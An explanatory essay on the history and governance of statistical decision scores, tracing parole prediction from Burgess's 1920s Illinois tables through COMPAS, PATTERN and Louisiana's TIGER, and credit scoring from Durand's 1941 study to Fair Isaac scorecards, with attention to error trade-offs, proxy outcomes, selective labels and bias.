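# Algorithmic decisions in recidivism prediction, credit scoring and hiring: their history and the case for governing them

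## What a decision score is and how it goes wrong

A decision score is a number, computed by a fixed rule from recorded facts about a person, that helps someone decide how to treat that person. Researchers built scores for American parole decisions in the 1920s, lenders took up automated scoring around the middle of the century, and employers now use scores to sort job applications. The credit score is the most familiar kind. A clerk may compute a score by adding up points on a form, or software may compute it from thousands of facts about each person. Either way, the score is a guess about whether a prisoner will commit another crime, a borrower will repay, or an applicant will do the job well.

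To build a score, a developer starts with records of people the organisation has already released, lent to or hired. The records show what was known about each person at the time of the decision and what happened afterwards. The developer looks for facts that tend to go with the outcome and chooses a rule that combines them into one number. The organisation then picks a threshold, the score at which the decision changes, for example from grant to refuse. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2020) expresses this in symbols. A score s estimates the probability that the outcome will happen to a person with recorded facts v. The person gets one decision if s is at least the threshold c and another if s is lower, so only the facts in v affect the decision.

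### From a paper tally to a learned model

The best-known early example comes from the sociologist Ernest Burgess, who worked with the Illinois Parole Board in the 1920s to find out which facts about a prisoner were associated with success or failure on parole. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes his method. Burgess scored each man 0 or 1 on 21 factors, including age, type of offence and whether he had held a job before, and added up the scores. Anyone with at least ten favourable factors counted as a likely success. Of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors, only one reoffended. Of the 25 men with fewer than five, 19 did.

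Some American courts still use a tally, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), when deciding whether to release someone before trial. According to *How the PSA Works*, a guide from the project Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), the tool uses nine factors to estimate three outcomes: failing to appear in court, a new arrest, and a new arrest for a violent crime. Unlike Burgess's factors, these carry different weights. The Laura & John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016) explains that each factor earns points according to how strongly it relates to the outcome. In most places, according to APPR, staff look up the nine facts, and software adds up the points. The software converts the points for the first two outcomes into scores from 1 to 6 and the points for violence into a yes-or-no flag. Each jurisdiction draws up its own table linking scores to release conditions,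 so the same score can lead to different treatment in neighbouring counties.

Philadelphia's probation department used a much more complex tool. The National Institute of Justice's *Predicting Recidivism Risk* (2013) describes it as a random forest, a method that builds many branching sequences of questions ("trees") and pools their answers. The version that went live in November 2011 used 12 facts about each person, including prior jail stays, ZIP code and years since the last serious offence, and had 500 trees with about 8.74 million decision points. It still had the same parts as Burgess's: past cases, recorded facts, an outcome (a serious crime within two years), a rule, and cut-offs that sort people into high, moderate and low risk.

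The difference is who works out the rule. Levy, Chasalow and Riley (2021), in *Algorithms and Decision-Making in the Public Sector*, point out that the word "algorithm" covers two things in machine learning: a training procedure that finds patterns in data, and the finished model that turns a new person's facts into a prediction. In Illinois, Burgess did the work of the training procedure himself. Software can find rules that no one would think to write down. A tally that gives a point for youth treats age as a single step, while in the Philadelphia model the chance of a high-risk forecast falls steeply in the early twenties, is about the same at 27 as at 40, and is close to zero from 50 onwards. Such a model can also make the weight of one fact depend on another, so that a juvenile record counts for less when a man is 60.

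Learned models can use far more facts as well. One online lender discussed below records 2,409 for each application. The input need not be a table of numbers, either. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) puts simple regressions and large language models in the same family of decision systems. Learned models can be much harder to check, since a prisoner could verify Burgess's sum with a pencil but nobody can do that with 8.74 million decision points. The score is still a summary of what happened to earlier people with similar records, and it is only as good as those records and the assumption that the future will resemble the past.

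### Two kinds of error

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan and 200 of them would default if they got it. The base rate, the share of a group that has the outcome being predicted, is then 20%. The lender uses an informative but imperfect score to flag likely defaulters. At one threshold, the lender flags 300 people, of whom 120 would default. At a stricter threshold, which requires a higher predicted risk, the lender flags only 150, of whom 80 would default.

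A false positive is a person flagged for a bad outcome who would not have had it, here a borrower who would have repaid. A false negative is a person who is not flagged but has the bad outcome. The false positive rate is the number of false positives divided by the 800 good borrowers, and the false negative rate is the number of false negatives divided by the 200 defaulters.

| | 300 flagged | 150 flagged |
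|---|---|---|
| Defaulters flagged | 120 | 80 |
| False positives | 180 | 70 |
| False negatives | 80 | 120 |
| False positive rate | 180/800 = 22.5% | 70/800 = 8.75% |
| False negative rate | 80/200 = 40% | 120/200 = 60% |
| All errors | 260 | 190 |

Moving to the stricter threshold means approving 110 more good borrowers and 40 more defaulters, which reduces total errors from 260 to 190. But total errors are a poor guide to which threshold is better, because the count treats refusing a good borrower and approving a defaulter as equally bad, and hardly any lender believes they are. By the same count, a lender who ignored the score and approved everyone would do better, with 200 errors, than the lender who flags 300, with 260.

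Which threshold is better depends on how much worse one error is than the other. If a false negative is r times as bad as a false positive, flagging a person whose chance of default is p makes sense when p × r is greater than 1 − p, which is the same as p greater than 1/(1 + r). If the two errors are equally bad, the cut-off is one half. *Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness in machine learning, works through this case first. Of the 150 people whom only the wider threshold flags, 40 would default, or about 27%, and 110 would repay. If the lender sets r at 2.6, the cut-off is about 28%, and as a group they should get their loans. Raising r to 3 lowers the cut-off to 25%, and the group should then be refused, including the 110 who would have repaid.

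Before anyone could build the model, Philadelphia's probation department had to state how much worse it was to under-supervise a person who went on to commit a serious crime than to supervise a harmless person intensively. It settled on 2.6 times worse. Geoffrey Barnes, one of the model's builders, told the National Institute of Justice that this balancing "is not the job of the team's statisticians", since the agency's leaders have to live with the errors. After weeks of looking at caseloads, officials also decided that roughly 15% of probationers should count as high risk, a share that reflected the department's staffing and budget as much as the probationers themselves.

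So choosing the threshold is a value judgement, which data can inform but not settle. It also matters whose losses r includes. A bank's accounts show unpaid loans but not what a refusal did to the applicant, and Mitchell and colleagues observe that the usual measures count every wrongful refusal as equally harmful, whether the loan was for an education or a holiday home. The two error rates also don't show who bears the errors. The Computing Community Consortium (CCC), an American body that convenes computing researchers, pointed out in *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* (2019) that two algorithms with identical error rates can make their mistakes about very different sets of people.

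The share of flagged people who would default depends on the base rate, which is the share of all applicants who would default. Suppose the wider threshold still flags 22.5% of people who would repay and misses 40% of those who would default, but is used in a town where only 20 applicants in 1,000 would default. It now flags 12 defaulters and about 220 people who would have repaid, so about 5% of flagged people would default, compared with 40% in the original group. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) reports a real mismatch of this sort with the PSA. In some jurisdictions that use the tool, the rate of violent reoffending is less than a tenth of the rate in the data behind it, and according to the paper, courts there detain too many people as a result.

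### When the record is not the thing

All of these sums assume that the outcome in the data is the outcome the decision maker cares about. Often it is a proxy outcome, a recorded event that stands in for the real concern. Judges worry about crime, but no database contains all crimes, so builders of risk scores mostly use arrests. Wang and colleagues list repayment or future salary as the proxy for creditworthiness at the lender Upstart, and success after joining a firm as the proxy for job performance at the hiring platform HireVue.

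Arrests can be a poor measure of offending, even for violent crime. In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) studied about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 American states recorded between 2007 and 2016, each with one offender and one victim. They chose violent crime because many researchers think arrests track offending best in that category. In Tennessee, simple assaults led to an arrest in 26% of cases in Memphis and 54% in and around Nashville. The figure was under 35% for Arkansas as a whole and 82% for Vermont. Only about one robbery in three ended in an arrest. Some of the variation may come from police agencies that leave unsolved incidents out of their reports, but those omissions would also be a problem for a score built on the same records.

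If two men each commit one assault after release, one in Memphis and one in Nashville, the Nashville man is twice as likely to enter the data as a reoffender. A score that uses location, or anything correlated with it, will then rate people like him as more dangerous, even though the difference lies in the policing. Contrary to what critics of these tools usually expect, police in these data made arrests in 56% of incidents with White offenders and 42% of those with Black offenders, largely because agencies that dealt with a larger share of Black offenders made fewer arrests overall. Fogliato and colleagues acknowledge ample evidence of the opposite pattern for drug and traffic offences. The bias in arrest data therefore has no single direction, and no simple correction will remove it.

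### The people missing from the data

The loan example also assumed that someone knows whether each of the 1,000 applicants would have repaid. A real lender who refuses 300 people never finds out that 180 of them would have repaid. Outcomes are visible only for people whom the organisation released, lent to or hired, a gap that researchers call selective labels.

Monedo, an online lender making small loans in Spain, approved 1,967 applications at random, including ones it would normally have refused, to see how such loans would turn out. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) compares them with the 39,579 applications that Monedo had accepted in the ordinary way. Of the ordinary acceptances, 39% went bad, meaning the borrower missed payments for at least three consecutive months, compared with 66% of the random approvals. Selection can't explain that whole gap.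 Monedo accepted about 69% of its ordinary applicants, so even if every applicant it refused had defaulted, the overall rate would have been about 58%. The random group must therefore have differed in some other way too.

The same work includes a simulation in which selection is the only source of distortion. When the score was tested on previously accepted applicants, the borrowers it approved appeared to have a default rate of 1.4%. On a representative sample of new applicants, the true default rate among those it approved was 21%, so a lender that relied on the first figure could get into serious financial trouble.

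Courts have the same gap in their data and fewer ways to fill it. A defendant in jail always appears for trial, as *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) points out, so the record shows an appearance that the detention itself caused. Statisticians can estimate what detained people would have done if released, but every method rests on assumptions that nobody can check. A lender can collect the missing outcomes by approving some applicants at random and absorbing the losses, but few people would accept a judge who released defendants at random.

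### Protected groups and the three positions

Errors are especially concerning when they fall on a protected group, meaning people who share a trait covered by discrimination law, such as race, sex, religion or disability. US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected trait, as a lender would by deducting points from women. Disparate impact means applying a neutral rule that harms a protected group more than others without sufficient justification, as a score that relies on ZIP codes might. Deleting race or sex from the data does not remove the problem because, as *Classification* explains, many facts that are each only weakly related to a trait can together reveal it.

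People who agree on most of this still disagree about what to do. The psychologist Paul Meehl argued in 1954 that a statistical rule will predict at least as well as an expert with the same facts when there are few possible outcomes, and those who follow him want scores to replace much human judgement. Participants in the CCC's workshop assumed that scores were already widely used and asked what regulation and monitoring they need. Wang and colleagues would treat any system that uses machine learning to decide people's treatment by predicting their futures as illegitimate until its developer shows how it avoids the flaws they describe, and on that view some decisions should not rest on prediction at all.

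## Predicting reoffending: from Illinois parole boards in the 1920s to software in court

American parole boards began to want predictions because of the indeterminate sentence, for which the law sets a minimum and a maximum term. A board later decides when to release the prisoner and whether to release him on parole, under supervision and subject to return if he breaks the conditions. The sociologist George Vold (1931), in *Prediction Methods and Parole*, gives the example of second-degree robbery in Minnesota, which carried two to fifteen years. After the usual reductions for good behaviour, the board could release a man after about 19 months or keep him for more than ten years. Its rules required members to weigh his history, character and conduct, but didn't specify how much each should count.

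### Hart's proposal and a scandal in Illinois

In 1923 Sam Warner, a professor at the University of Oregon, used the files of the Massachusetts Reformatory to compare 300 men who had kept their parole with 300 who had violated it, on about sixty items of information. The two groups looked so alike that he thought the parole board was right to keep ignoring nearly all of this information.

Hornell Hart, a child-welfare researcher in Iowa, replied the same year that using those records could cut violations by half. In one of his examples, as Vold reports it, 4% of the violators and none of the successes said their mothers had been arrested or jailed. That is about 12 men. If each had been equally likely to land in either group, the chance of all 12 being violators would have been less than 1 in 4,000.

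A fact that applies to 12 men in 600 is of little use alone, so Hart proposed combining many such weak signs into a "prognostic score". The board could then look up how often earlier men with similar scores had violated parole. Hart did not build the score himself, but in his illustration 19% of men scoring 93 had violated parole, compared with 80% of men scoring 21.

Illinois soon had a pressing reason to try it. In May 1926 a grand jury at Joliet was examining the state's parole records, and Decatur's Herald and Review (1926) expected the jurors to censure a state official and ask for his resignation. The newspaper also reported that a witness named Colvin denied knowing anything about an alleged "mill" in Chicago. By August a New Zealand newspaper, the Dunstan Times, had reported in *Prison That Pardons All Convicts* (1926) that the jury had summoned the governor, Len Small. NBC Chicago's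 *The 12 Most Corrupt Public Officials In Illinois History* quotes a biographer who wrote that Small sold thousands of pardons and paroles, some of them to Al Capone. The biography is hostile, and the true number of sales is uncertain.

Hinton Clabaugh, who headed the parole board after the scandal, commissioned an inquiry from Ernest Burgess, Burgess's research assistant John Landesco, a judge and a law dean. Burgess wrote the part on predicting success on parole. A score computed from a man's file had an obvious attraction in Illinois then, because a board member would find it harder to sell than his own opinion.

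### Burgess's arithmetic

Burgess took the files of 3,000 paroled men, 1,000 from each of three Illinois institutions, and sorted them by 21 factors. For each factor, he calculated how often the men in each category had violated parole. At Joliet the overall violation rate was 28.4%. It was 44.4% among men with no previous work record, 30.3% among those with casual work, 24.3% among those with irregular work and 12.2% among those with regular work. A man got one point for each factor on which his category's rate was below average, so irregular and regular workers both got a point and the other two groups got none.

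This scoring method was crude. Irregular workers received the same credit as regular workers, though they were much closer to casual workers. Every factor also counted equally, however strongly it was related to the outcome.

Burgess then added up each man's points and calculated the violation rate at each total. His famous table covers only the 1,000 men from Joliet, though some later accounts give 3,000, the number in the whole study. Vold confirms the smaller figure, and the table's groups add up to exactly 1,000.

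| Points | Men | Violated parole | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16–21 | 68 | 1 | 1.5% |
| 14–15 | 140 | 3 | 2.2% |
| 13 | 91 | 8 | 8.8% |
| 12 | 106 | 16 | 15.1% |
| 11 | 110 | 25 | 22.7% |
| 10 | 88 | 30 | 34.1% |
| 7–9 | 287 | 126 | 43.9% |
| 5–6 | 85 | 57 | 67.1% |
| 2–4 | 25 | 19 | 76.0% |

The top and bottom rows are the extremes that Recht cites. However, "violated" is broader than "reoffended". The original table, reprinted in Schuessler's *Parole Prediction* (1955), separates minor violations from major ones, and three of the 19 failures in the bottom group were minor.

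The steady rise from 1.5% to 76% shows that the points ranked the men well, but they were a much weaker basis for yes-or-no decisions. If the board had refused everyone with fewer than ten points, it would have kept back 397 men, of whom about 195 would have succeeded, and released 83 who went on to violate parole. That makes 278 errors, against 285 if the board had simply released everybody. Refusing only the 110 men with fewer than seven points would have produced about 243 errors, 15% fewer than releasing everybody.

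That result was typical. Schuessler reports that Lloyd Ohlin and Otis Dudley Duncan checked 22 published tables in 1949 and found that the average table reduced errors by only 16% compared with making the same prediction for everyone. Most prisoners had scores near the middle, where the violation rate was close to the average, so the board learned little from the score. Counting errors doesn't account for which kind of mistake is worse, but this count shows how much of the table's apparent power came from a few small groups.

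### What the points measured

Some of Burgess's 21 factors, such as work record and previous convictions, would seem normal today, but others would not, including nationality and race, mental age, psychiatric personality type and neighbourhood. Another factor was "social type", with categories such as hobo, ne'er-do-well, gangster, recent immigrant and farm boy. Vold complained that one man could be a hobo, drunkard, drug addict and gangster at once, and doubted that anyone else could sort 1,000 cases the way Burgess had.

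Clark Tibbitts (1931), in *Success or Failure on Parole Can be Predicted*, extended the method to 3,000 youths paroled from the Illinois reformatory at Pontiac. He ignored categories whose violation rate was within five percentage points of the average and assigned "white marks" and "black marks" to the rest. Being Black earned a black mark, as did coming from or returning to a Black neighbourhood, so an equal-weight tally could count a youth's race more than once.

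Eleanor and Sheldon Glueck, a couple working at Harvard, showed at about the same time that a score could leave out race and ethnicity. Theirs used six weighted factors covering criminal record, work habits and mental abnormality. But they also wanted a tribunal of psychiatrists and other experts to replace the judge at sentencing, with power to hold dangerous people for life.

Stevenson and Cox (2026), in *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice*, argue that these features were not accidental. They use "eugenic criminology" to mean the belief that most crime comes from a class of people who are defective from birth. People who held this belief saw the indeterminate sentence as a way to release "normal" offenders quickly and confine the rest for as long as possible, which would also stop them having children. Parole boards then needed a way to tell the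 two groups apart, and they found one in statistics, a field that committed eugenicists had done much to create.

Personal connections support the argument. Hornell Hart shared the eugenic beliefs of his father, a Russell Sage Foundation official who had called in 1913 for the permanent confinement of "feeble-minded" prisoners in colonies. Burgess belonged to the American Eugenics Society. His 1924 textbook praised the eugenicist Charles Davenport and reprinted a passage recommending that society segregate "defectives" during their reproductive years.

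The evidence of eugenic thinking is strong for the Gluecks, who wrote openly about inborn criminal tendencies, but more circumstantial for Burgess. He wrote little about biology, and his textbook treated crime as a product of both human nature and social forces. Historians have usually credited his department at Chicago with undermining eugenic ideas. Stevenson and Cox concede that membership and an admiring citation made him "simply a man of his time".

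Their best evidence about Burgess is his list of factors. Nearly all of them were fixed by the time a man was sentenced, and the only one that could reflect any change in him was his punishment record in prison. A score built this way can hardly detect reform, although reform was supposed to be the reason for parole. A more ordinary explanation is that Burgess used what was in the files, and critics at the time attacked the early studies for relying on them.

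Burgess said he wanted to defend parole against its opponents. In a speech to prison officials, *Protecting the Public by Parole and by Parole Prediction*, Burgess (1936) said the public believed parole boards were turning criminals loose, and argued that supervised release was safer than releasing men unsupervised at the end of their terms. He asked for more probation for first offenders, training and work in prison, and a board free of politics. Prediction, the last of his six conditions, was meant to protect the public against "the habitual and professional criminal".

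The two accounts are more compatible than they first appear. Burgess defended early release for many prisoners partly by promising longer confinement for a few, and the eugenicists also wanted to sort people into those groups. Later scores do not necessarily have the same purpose. Stevenson and Cox reject the idea that bad origins automatically condemn a tool, and they accept that officials could use one to hand out support. They also say that predicting crime by statistics is not necessarily worse than relying on a judge's intuition. But they worry that the phrase "high risk" may still encourage people to see a fixed criminal type instead of someone in a bad situation.

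### Illinois tries it alone

Illinois began using scores in parole decisions in 1933. By 1936 it had three prediction tables: the original one at Joliet, one at Pontiac based on 3,000 cases and one at Menard based on 2,772. For each case, a "sociologist and actuary" gave the parole board a statement, for example that the prisoner belonged to a group in which 30% violated parole. The board also had a psychiatrist's report, a criminal history and an account of the man's job and home arrangements, and it held a hearing with him. Burgess warned that the statement "does not serve its purpose if it is used too mechanically". Parole officers also got a copy of the statement so that they could try to prevent the predicted failures.

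After three years Burgess declared the method a success. At one prison, parolees had violated 24.4% less often than the table predicted. At another they had violated 40% less often, or 18.8% after he adjusted for the board choosing lower-risk prisoners. He credited careful selection, closer supervision and a more efficient justice system.

An outdated table could also explain these figures. If violation rates fall for everyone, a table built on earlier parolees will overstate each new parolee's risk. Michael Hakeem later compared the violation rates of 1,108 men paroled in 1939 and 1940 with the forecasts from a revised Illinois table and found them consistently lower, by about 13% on average. Ohlin found the same thing in 8,013 cases. His remedy was to revise the table every year, using the number of violations in the first year of parole to estimate the five-year total. He also showed that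 12 factors predicted as well as Burgess's 21.

A federal study had shown even more clearly that a prediction table could fail on new prisoners. Barkev Sanders built a table from 5,683 prisoners released in the year to June 1934, with violation rates that rose smoothly from one score group to the next. When he applied it to 2,838 people released in the following six months, the rates no longer rose smoothly. Burgess had never tested his Joliet table this way, since he chose the points and measured the results on the same men.

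Results like these gave other states little reason to adopt the tables quickly. When Schuessler reviewed the field in 1954, Illinois was still the only state using them for parole, and according to Stevenson and Cox it remained the only one until the 1960s. Schuessler attributed the slow spread to politics, law, money and ideology, but he also admitted that the tables had not greatly reduced the uncertainty about any individual. He thought the calculations were sound but relied on poor data.

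### From criminal records to personal needs

The federal parole board adopted a score in the early 1970s and gave it more force than Illinois had. The Salient Factor Score originally ran from 0 to 11, with higher scores meaning lower risk, and was based largely on past convictions, past imprisonment and the person's age when first locked up. Officials used a grid that combined the score with the seriousness of the offence. Each cell gave the range of months a prisoner would normally serve, and the board had to give reasons for going outside it.

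Early versions also gave credit for schooling and steady work. By 1981 the US Parole Commission, the board's successor, had removed both. That addressed the complaint that people scored worse for being poor, but it left almost nothing in the score a prisoner could improve. Congress then abolished parole for federal crimes committed from November 1987 on.

Corrections researchers sort risk tools into generations. The first is an expert's unaided judgement, and the second is a score based mostly on a fixed record, like Burgess's or the federal one. Third-generation tools add "needs", meaning problems linked to crime that a person might overcome. Illinois's first prison actuary, Ferris Laune, had already suggested measuring prisoners' changing attitudes in the 1930s. The best-known third-generation tool is the Level of Service Inventory–Revised (LSI-R), which the Canadian psychologists Don Andrews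 and James Bonta published in 1995. An interviewer works through 54 items on topics such as criminal history, work, money, housing, friends, drinking and attitudes, and adds up the ones that count against the person.

The LSI-R is attractive because staff can act on what they find. Someone who is out of work gets help looking for a job, and their score falls if they find one. But when a judge uses the same score to choose a sentence, unemployment and bad housing become reasons for more punishment. Whether it is fair to count these factors depends heavily on what happens to the people who score badly.

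Virginia brought scoring directly into sentencing. When its legislature abolished parole in the 1990s, it asked the state's sentencing commission to identify, among non-violent offenders bound for prison, a quarter who could safely receive another sentence. The commission produced a short points worksheet and took it statewide in 2002. People with low totals were recommended for an alternative to prison, though judges could ignore the recommendation. The worksheet covered age, sex, employment and marital status as well as the criminal record, so a young, single, unemployed man had points against him before his record was counted. As in Philadelphia, a policy target helped set the threshold.

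COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) belongs to the fourth generation of tools, which tie risk and needs scores to a plan for managing the person's case from start to finish. Northpointe, now called Equivant, developed it in the late 1990s and sells it to courts and corrections agencies. A widely circulated version of its questionnaire has 137 questions, some of which staff answer from records and some of which they put to the defendant. The questions cover whether a parent ever went to jail, how many of the person's friends use illegal drugs and how often the person got into fights at school. Defendants also say whether they agree that a hungry person has a right to steal. None of the questions is about race.

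Most of those answers count towards the needs scales and don't affect the risk scores. Northpointe's guide for practitioners describes the score for violent reoffending as a weighted sum of five inputs, which is fewer than Burgess's tally used, although the form looks far more elaborate. The score falls with age and with age at first arrest, and rises with a history of violence, a history of breaking the rules of supervision, and problems with work and education. The company keeps the weights secret.

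The software reports each result as a number from 1 to 10 that ranks the person against a comparison group. A 7 means that the raw score falls in the seventh-lowest tenth of that group, not that the person has a 70% chance of reoffending. Burgess's table gave the board an actual violation rate, whereas someone who sees only a COMPAS rank has to find that rate elsewhere. In *State v. Loomis* in 2016, Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consider COMPAS at sentencing. That year, the non-profit newsroom ProPublica reported that the software's error rates differed for Black and White defendants.

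Scores are now routine in American criminal justice. Stevenson and Cox report that more than 1,000 counties use them in decisions about bail and pretrial detention, and at least 27 states use them in sentencing.

Prediction tools have also returned to federal prisons. The First Step Act of 2018 required the Justice Department to build a tool that could reassess prisoners as they changed. The tool, PATTERN (Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs), has separate versions for men and women and for general and violent reoffending. It places each person in one of four categories, from minimum to high risk. Prisoners can earn time credits by taking part in approved programmes, but generally only those in the minimum and low categories can use the credits to leave prison early. Completing programmes and recent good conduct lower a prisoner's risk score, which addresses one of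 the main objections to Burgess's method.

At the end of 2021, a Justice Department review of PATTERN, the risk assessment tool used in federal prisons, disclosed coding and scoring mistakes that had put about 14,000 people in the wrong risk category. The review also found that the tool's general version overpredicted reoffending among Black, Hispanic and Asian prisoners relative to White prisoners. The department issued a new version in 2022 that corrected the calculation errors, but the outcome it predicts is still largely rearrest, and arrest records reflect uneven policing.

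### Louisiana turns a score into a bar

Louisiana has gone further than any other state in letting a risk score decide. Its tool, TIGER (Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry), grew out of a 2014 federal initiative to help states reduce their prison populations, according to Route Fifty (2025). WWNO (2025) describes its original purpose as rehabilitative. Louisiana State University, whose researchers worked on the tool, says Theortric Givens left Angola prison after 44 years partly because TIGER rated him low risk.

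Under a 2024 Louisiana law, only prisoners whom TIGER rates as low risk can seek parole. Seven national experts told ProPublica and Verite News that no other state uses risk scores to automatically bar large numbers of prisoners from parole. One of those barred is a man named Alexander, who cannot read or write. He was paroled after a 1994 drug possession conviction, then broke the terms by drinking and staying out after curfew. TIGER gives heavy weight to past parole violations, as Route Fifty explains, so the violation counted against him three decades later.

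In Burgess's Illinois, a man with a bad score could still get a hearing, where the board might learn something that wasn't in his file. In Louisiana, a bad TIGER score can prevent a prisoner from getting a hearing at all. The score also doesn't account for efforts at rehabilitation, so a prisoner who has changed may have no way to show anyone.

The rule was still in force in January 2026, when WRKF reported that the board had held 714 parole hearings in Governor Jeff Landry's first two years in office, down 60% from 1,785 in the two years before. The score can't account for all of the decline, because the state had also begun to require three years without a disciplinary offence instead of one.

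One exception came in August 2025, when the board considered prisoners for release into deportation. ProPublica reported that neither the low-risk requirement nor the disciplinary rule applied to them. The board's director defended this as "fundamentally different" from ordinary parole, because the state was not judging whether the men were ready to live under supervision in the community.

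## Scoring borrowers: from Durand's 1941 loan study to automated lending

Lenders making thousands of small loans could not afford to study every borrower closely, whereas a parole board could give each prisoner a hearing. In the 1930s most American instalment loans were for less than $500, and the typical borrower repaid them monthly out of wages. The economist David Durand studied this business for the National Bureau of Economic Research, a private research organisation. In *Scope and Purpose of the Study*, Durand (1941) explained that lenders had to settle for a routine check and limited information.

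### Credit files and character

Some of that information came from credit bureaus, firms that collect records of how people have paid their debts and sell them to lenders. They appeared in the late nineteenth century, according to the Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007). Shared records made it harder for people with poor payment histories to go to new lenders and not mention the old ones. But as late as the 1960s, even the largest bureaus covered only a few cities.

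Loan officers combined the file with their own opinion of the applicant. In *Factors Affecting Credit Risk in Personal Lending*, Chapman (1940) reports how 126 banks ranked the facts they considered other than income. Banks most often put character and reputation first (30 did), and just over half had steady employment in their top three. It's hard to know exactly what they meant by these terms. By "credit rating", for example, a banker might have meant the applicant's reputation, his payment record or the bank's own overall opinion of him.

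A few lenders were already using points to rate applicants before Durand's 1941 study. Kiviat (2019) traces the practice to the 1930s, when the Chicago mail-order company Spiegel and some banks and finance companies scored applicants on factors including occupation, income, marital status, race and neighbourhood. Professionals got more points than labourers, and homeowners more than tenants.

### Durand's test of what lenders believed

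Durand collected about 7,200 loans from 37 lenders to find out which of these facts were actually correlated with repayment. He asked each lender for roughly equal numbers of good and bad loans. Bad loans were so rare that a random sample of 200 might have contained only a handful, too few to compare with the good ones.

In *How Risks Can Be Studied* (1941), Durand compares 100 good and 100 bad loans from a New England bank. The good borrowers had been in their occupation for an average of 10.76 years, and the bad ones for 7.16. By a standard statistical test, chance alone would produce such a gap less than one time in a hundred.

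A real difference can still be too small to use, so Durand also calculated what he called an efficiency index. Borrowers with under ten years in their occupation accounted for 78% of the bad loans and 54.5% of the good ones. The index is the difference between those percentages, 23.5. An index of 0 would mean that refusing that group removed the same share of good and bad loans, and 100 would mean that it removed every bad loan and no good ones. Requiring ten years in an occupation would turn away more than half of the bank's good customers.

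Most facts had a lower index than that. The highest was 46, for the size of the down payment on a new car. Among bank borrowers, the best sign of a good loan was having a bank account. Chapman found that 44.6% of good loans and 21.5% of bad ones went to borrowers who had one. Women repaid better than men, which puzzled several credit executives, according to Durand's *Summary of Findings* (1941). Chapman suggested that this was because women borrowers more often had clerical jobs, which went with good repayment.

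Durand was most surprised that income hardly mattered for cash loans. In *Findings of Risk Factor Studies* (1941) he offers two explanations. A steady income and the ability to live within it might matter more than the amount. Lenders had also already turned away the poorest applicants, so the data contained few people whose income was too low.

The second explanation is the problem of selective labels, which Durand and Chapman both understood. A low index for income meant that lenders had little to gain by being stricter about income, but it didn't show that they could safely be less strict. Both men suggested that a lender could learn about the people it would normally refuse by making experimental loans to some of them, as Monedo did in Spain about eighty years later.

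Durand then combined several facts about a borrower into a credit-rating formula. *Appraisal of Results* (1941) gives the example of a young mechanic who has had his job and home for less than three years and has no bank account, life insurance or property. His rating is below 0.50, and people in that range were four times as common among bad loans as among good ones. People rated 2.25 or higher were a fifth as common among bad loans as among good ones. If 2% of a bank's loans usually go bad, Durand's rough method estimates that 8% (4 × 2%) of loans to people in the mechanic's range will go bad, compared with 0.4% (0.2 × 2%) of loans to people in the top range.

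Whether the bank should refuse the mechanic depends on its costs. Suppose that for every $100 of revenue, the bank spends $15 on late payments and losses and $60 on everything else, including $20 of overhead it would have to pay anyway. Refusing a loan then saves $40 plus the cost of collection and losses. If that cost is four times the average for the mechanic, it comes to $60, so refusing him saves the bank $100 and loses it $100 of revenue, which puts even the formula's worst group at the break-even point.

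Durand concluded that the lenders in his study had probably been careful enough already. He thought the formulas would interest students of statistics more than credit executives, partly because he had no data on character or past payments, which mattered a great deal to lenders. Histories of credit scoring still usually begin with him. Poon (2007), in *Scorecards as Devices for Consumer Credit*, doubts that he had much influence on practice, since retailers and lenders were working out their own systems from the 1940s. Spiegel's system in the 1950s relied on teams of women with punch cards and 42-pound calculators.

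### Fair, Isaac and a card that clerks could add up

The engineer Bill Fair and the mathematician Earl Isaac started Fair, Isaac and Company, which made credit scoring an industry, in a California apartment building in 1956 with about $2,400. They wrote to fifty of the country's top lenders to explain credit scoring, and only American Investment, a finance company in St. Louis, replied. In 1958 the company gave American Investment the first commercially produced scorecards, and two years later it had a system for all 800 of the lender's offices.

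A scorecard was originally a printed card. Clerks in small-town offices had no calculators, so they needed a card that let them look up a number for each answer and add up the numbers. To make a scorecard, the firm's analysts travelled to loan offices in shopping centres and collected samples of past loans from handwritten ledger cards.

Willis's *Development and Interpretation of a Credit Risk Evaluation Instrument* (1988) printed a complete scorecard from a medium-sized bank in the American mid-South. One of his examples is an office worker who is buying a home.

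| Fact | Applicant | Points | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time at address | 2 years | 23 | 12–38 |
| Housing | Buying | 32 | 10–32 |
| Monthly housing payment | $600 | 19 | 5–19 |
| People in household | 4 | 36 | 26–52 |
| Time in job | 5 years | 9 | 4–13 |
| Occupation | Office worker | 25 | 14–38 |
| Savings account | No | 22 | 22–43 |
| Has paid off a bank loan | Yes | 60 | 14–60 |
| Monthly income | $1,800 | 14 | 7–22 |
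| **Total** | | **240** | **114–317** |

Willis suggests approving anyone with at least 240 points, refusing anyone below 170 and sending the rest to a supervisor, so this applicant is narrowly approved automatically. An otherwise identical applicant who had never paid off a bank loan would score 194 and go to the supervisor. Some of the points look odd because the card reflects patterns in past loans, whether or not anyone can explain them. For example, a large monthly payment earns more points than owning a home outright.

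Fishelson-Holstine, a vice-president of Fair Isaac, claims in *The Role of Credit Scoring in Increasing Homeownership for Underserved Populations* (2004) that scoring typically lets a lender cut losses by 20–30% while approving as many people, or approve 20–30% more people with the same losses. Rona-Tas, in *Credit assessment as formalized vaticination*, notes that most of the evidence comparing scores with loan officers came from Fair Isaac, and that there was surprisingly little direct evidence of any kind.

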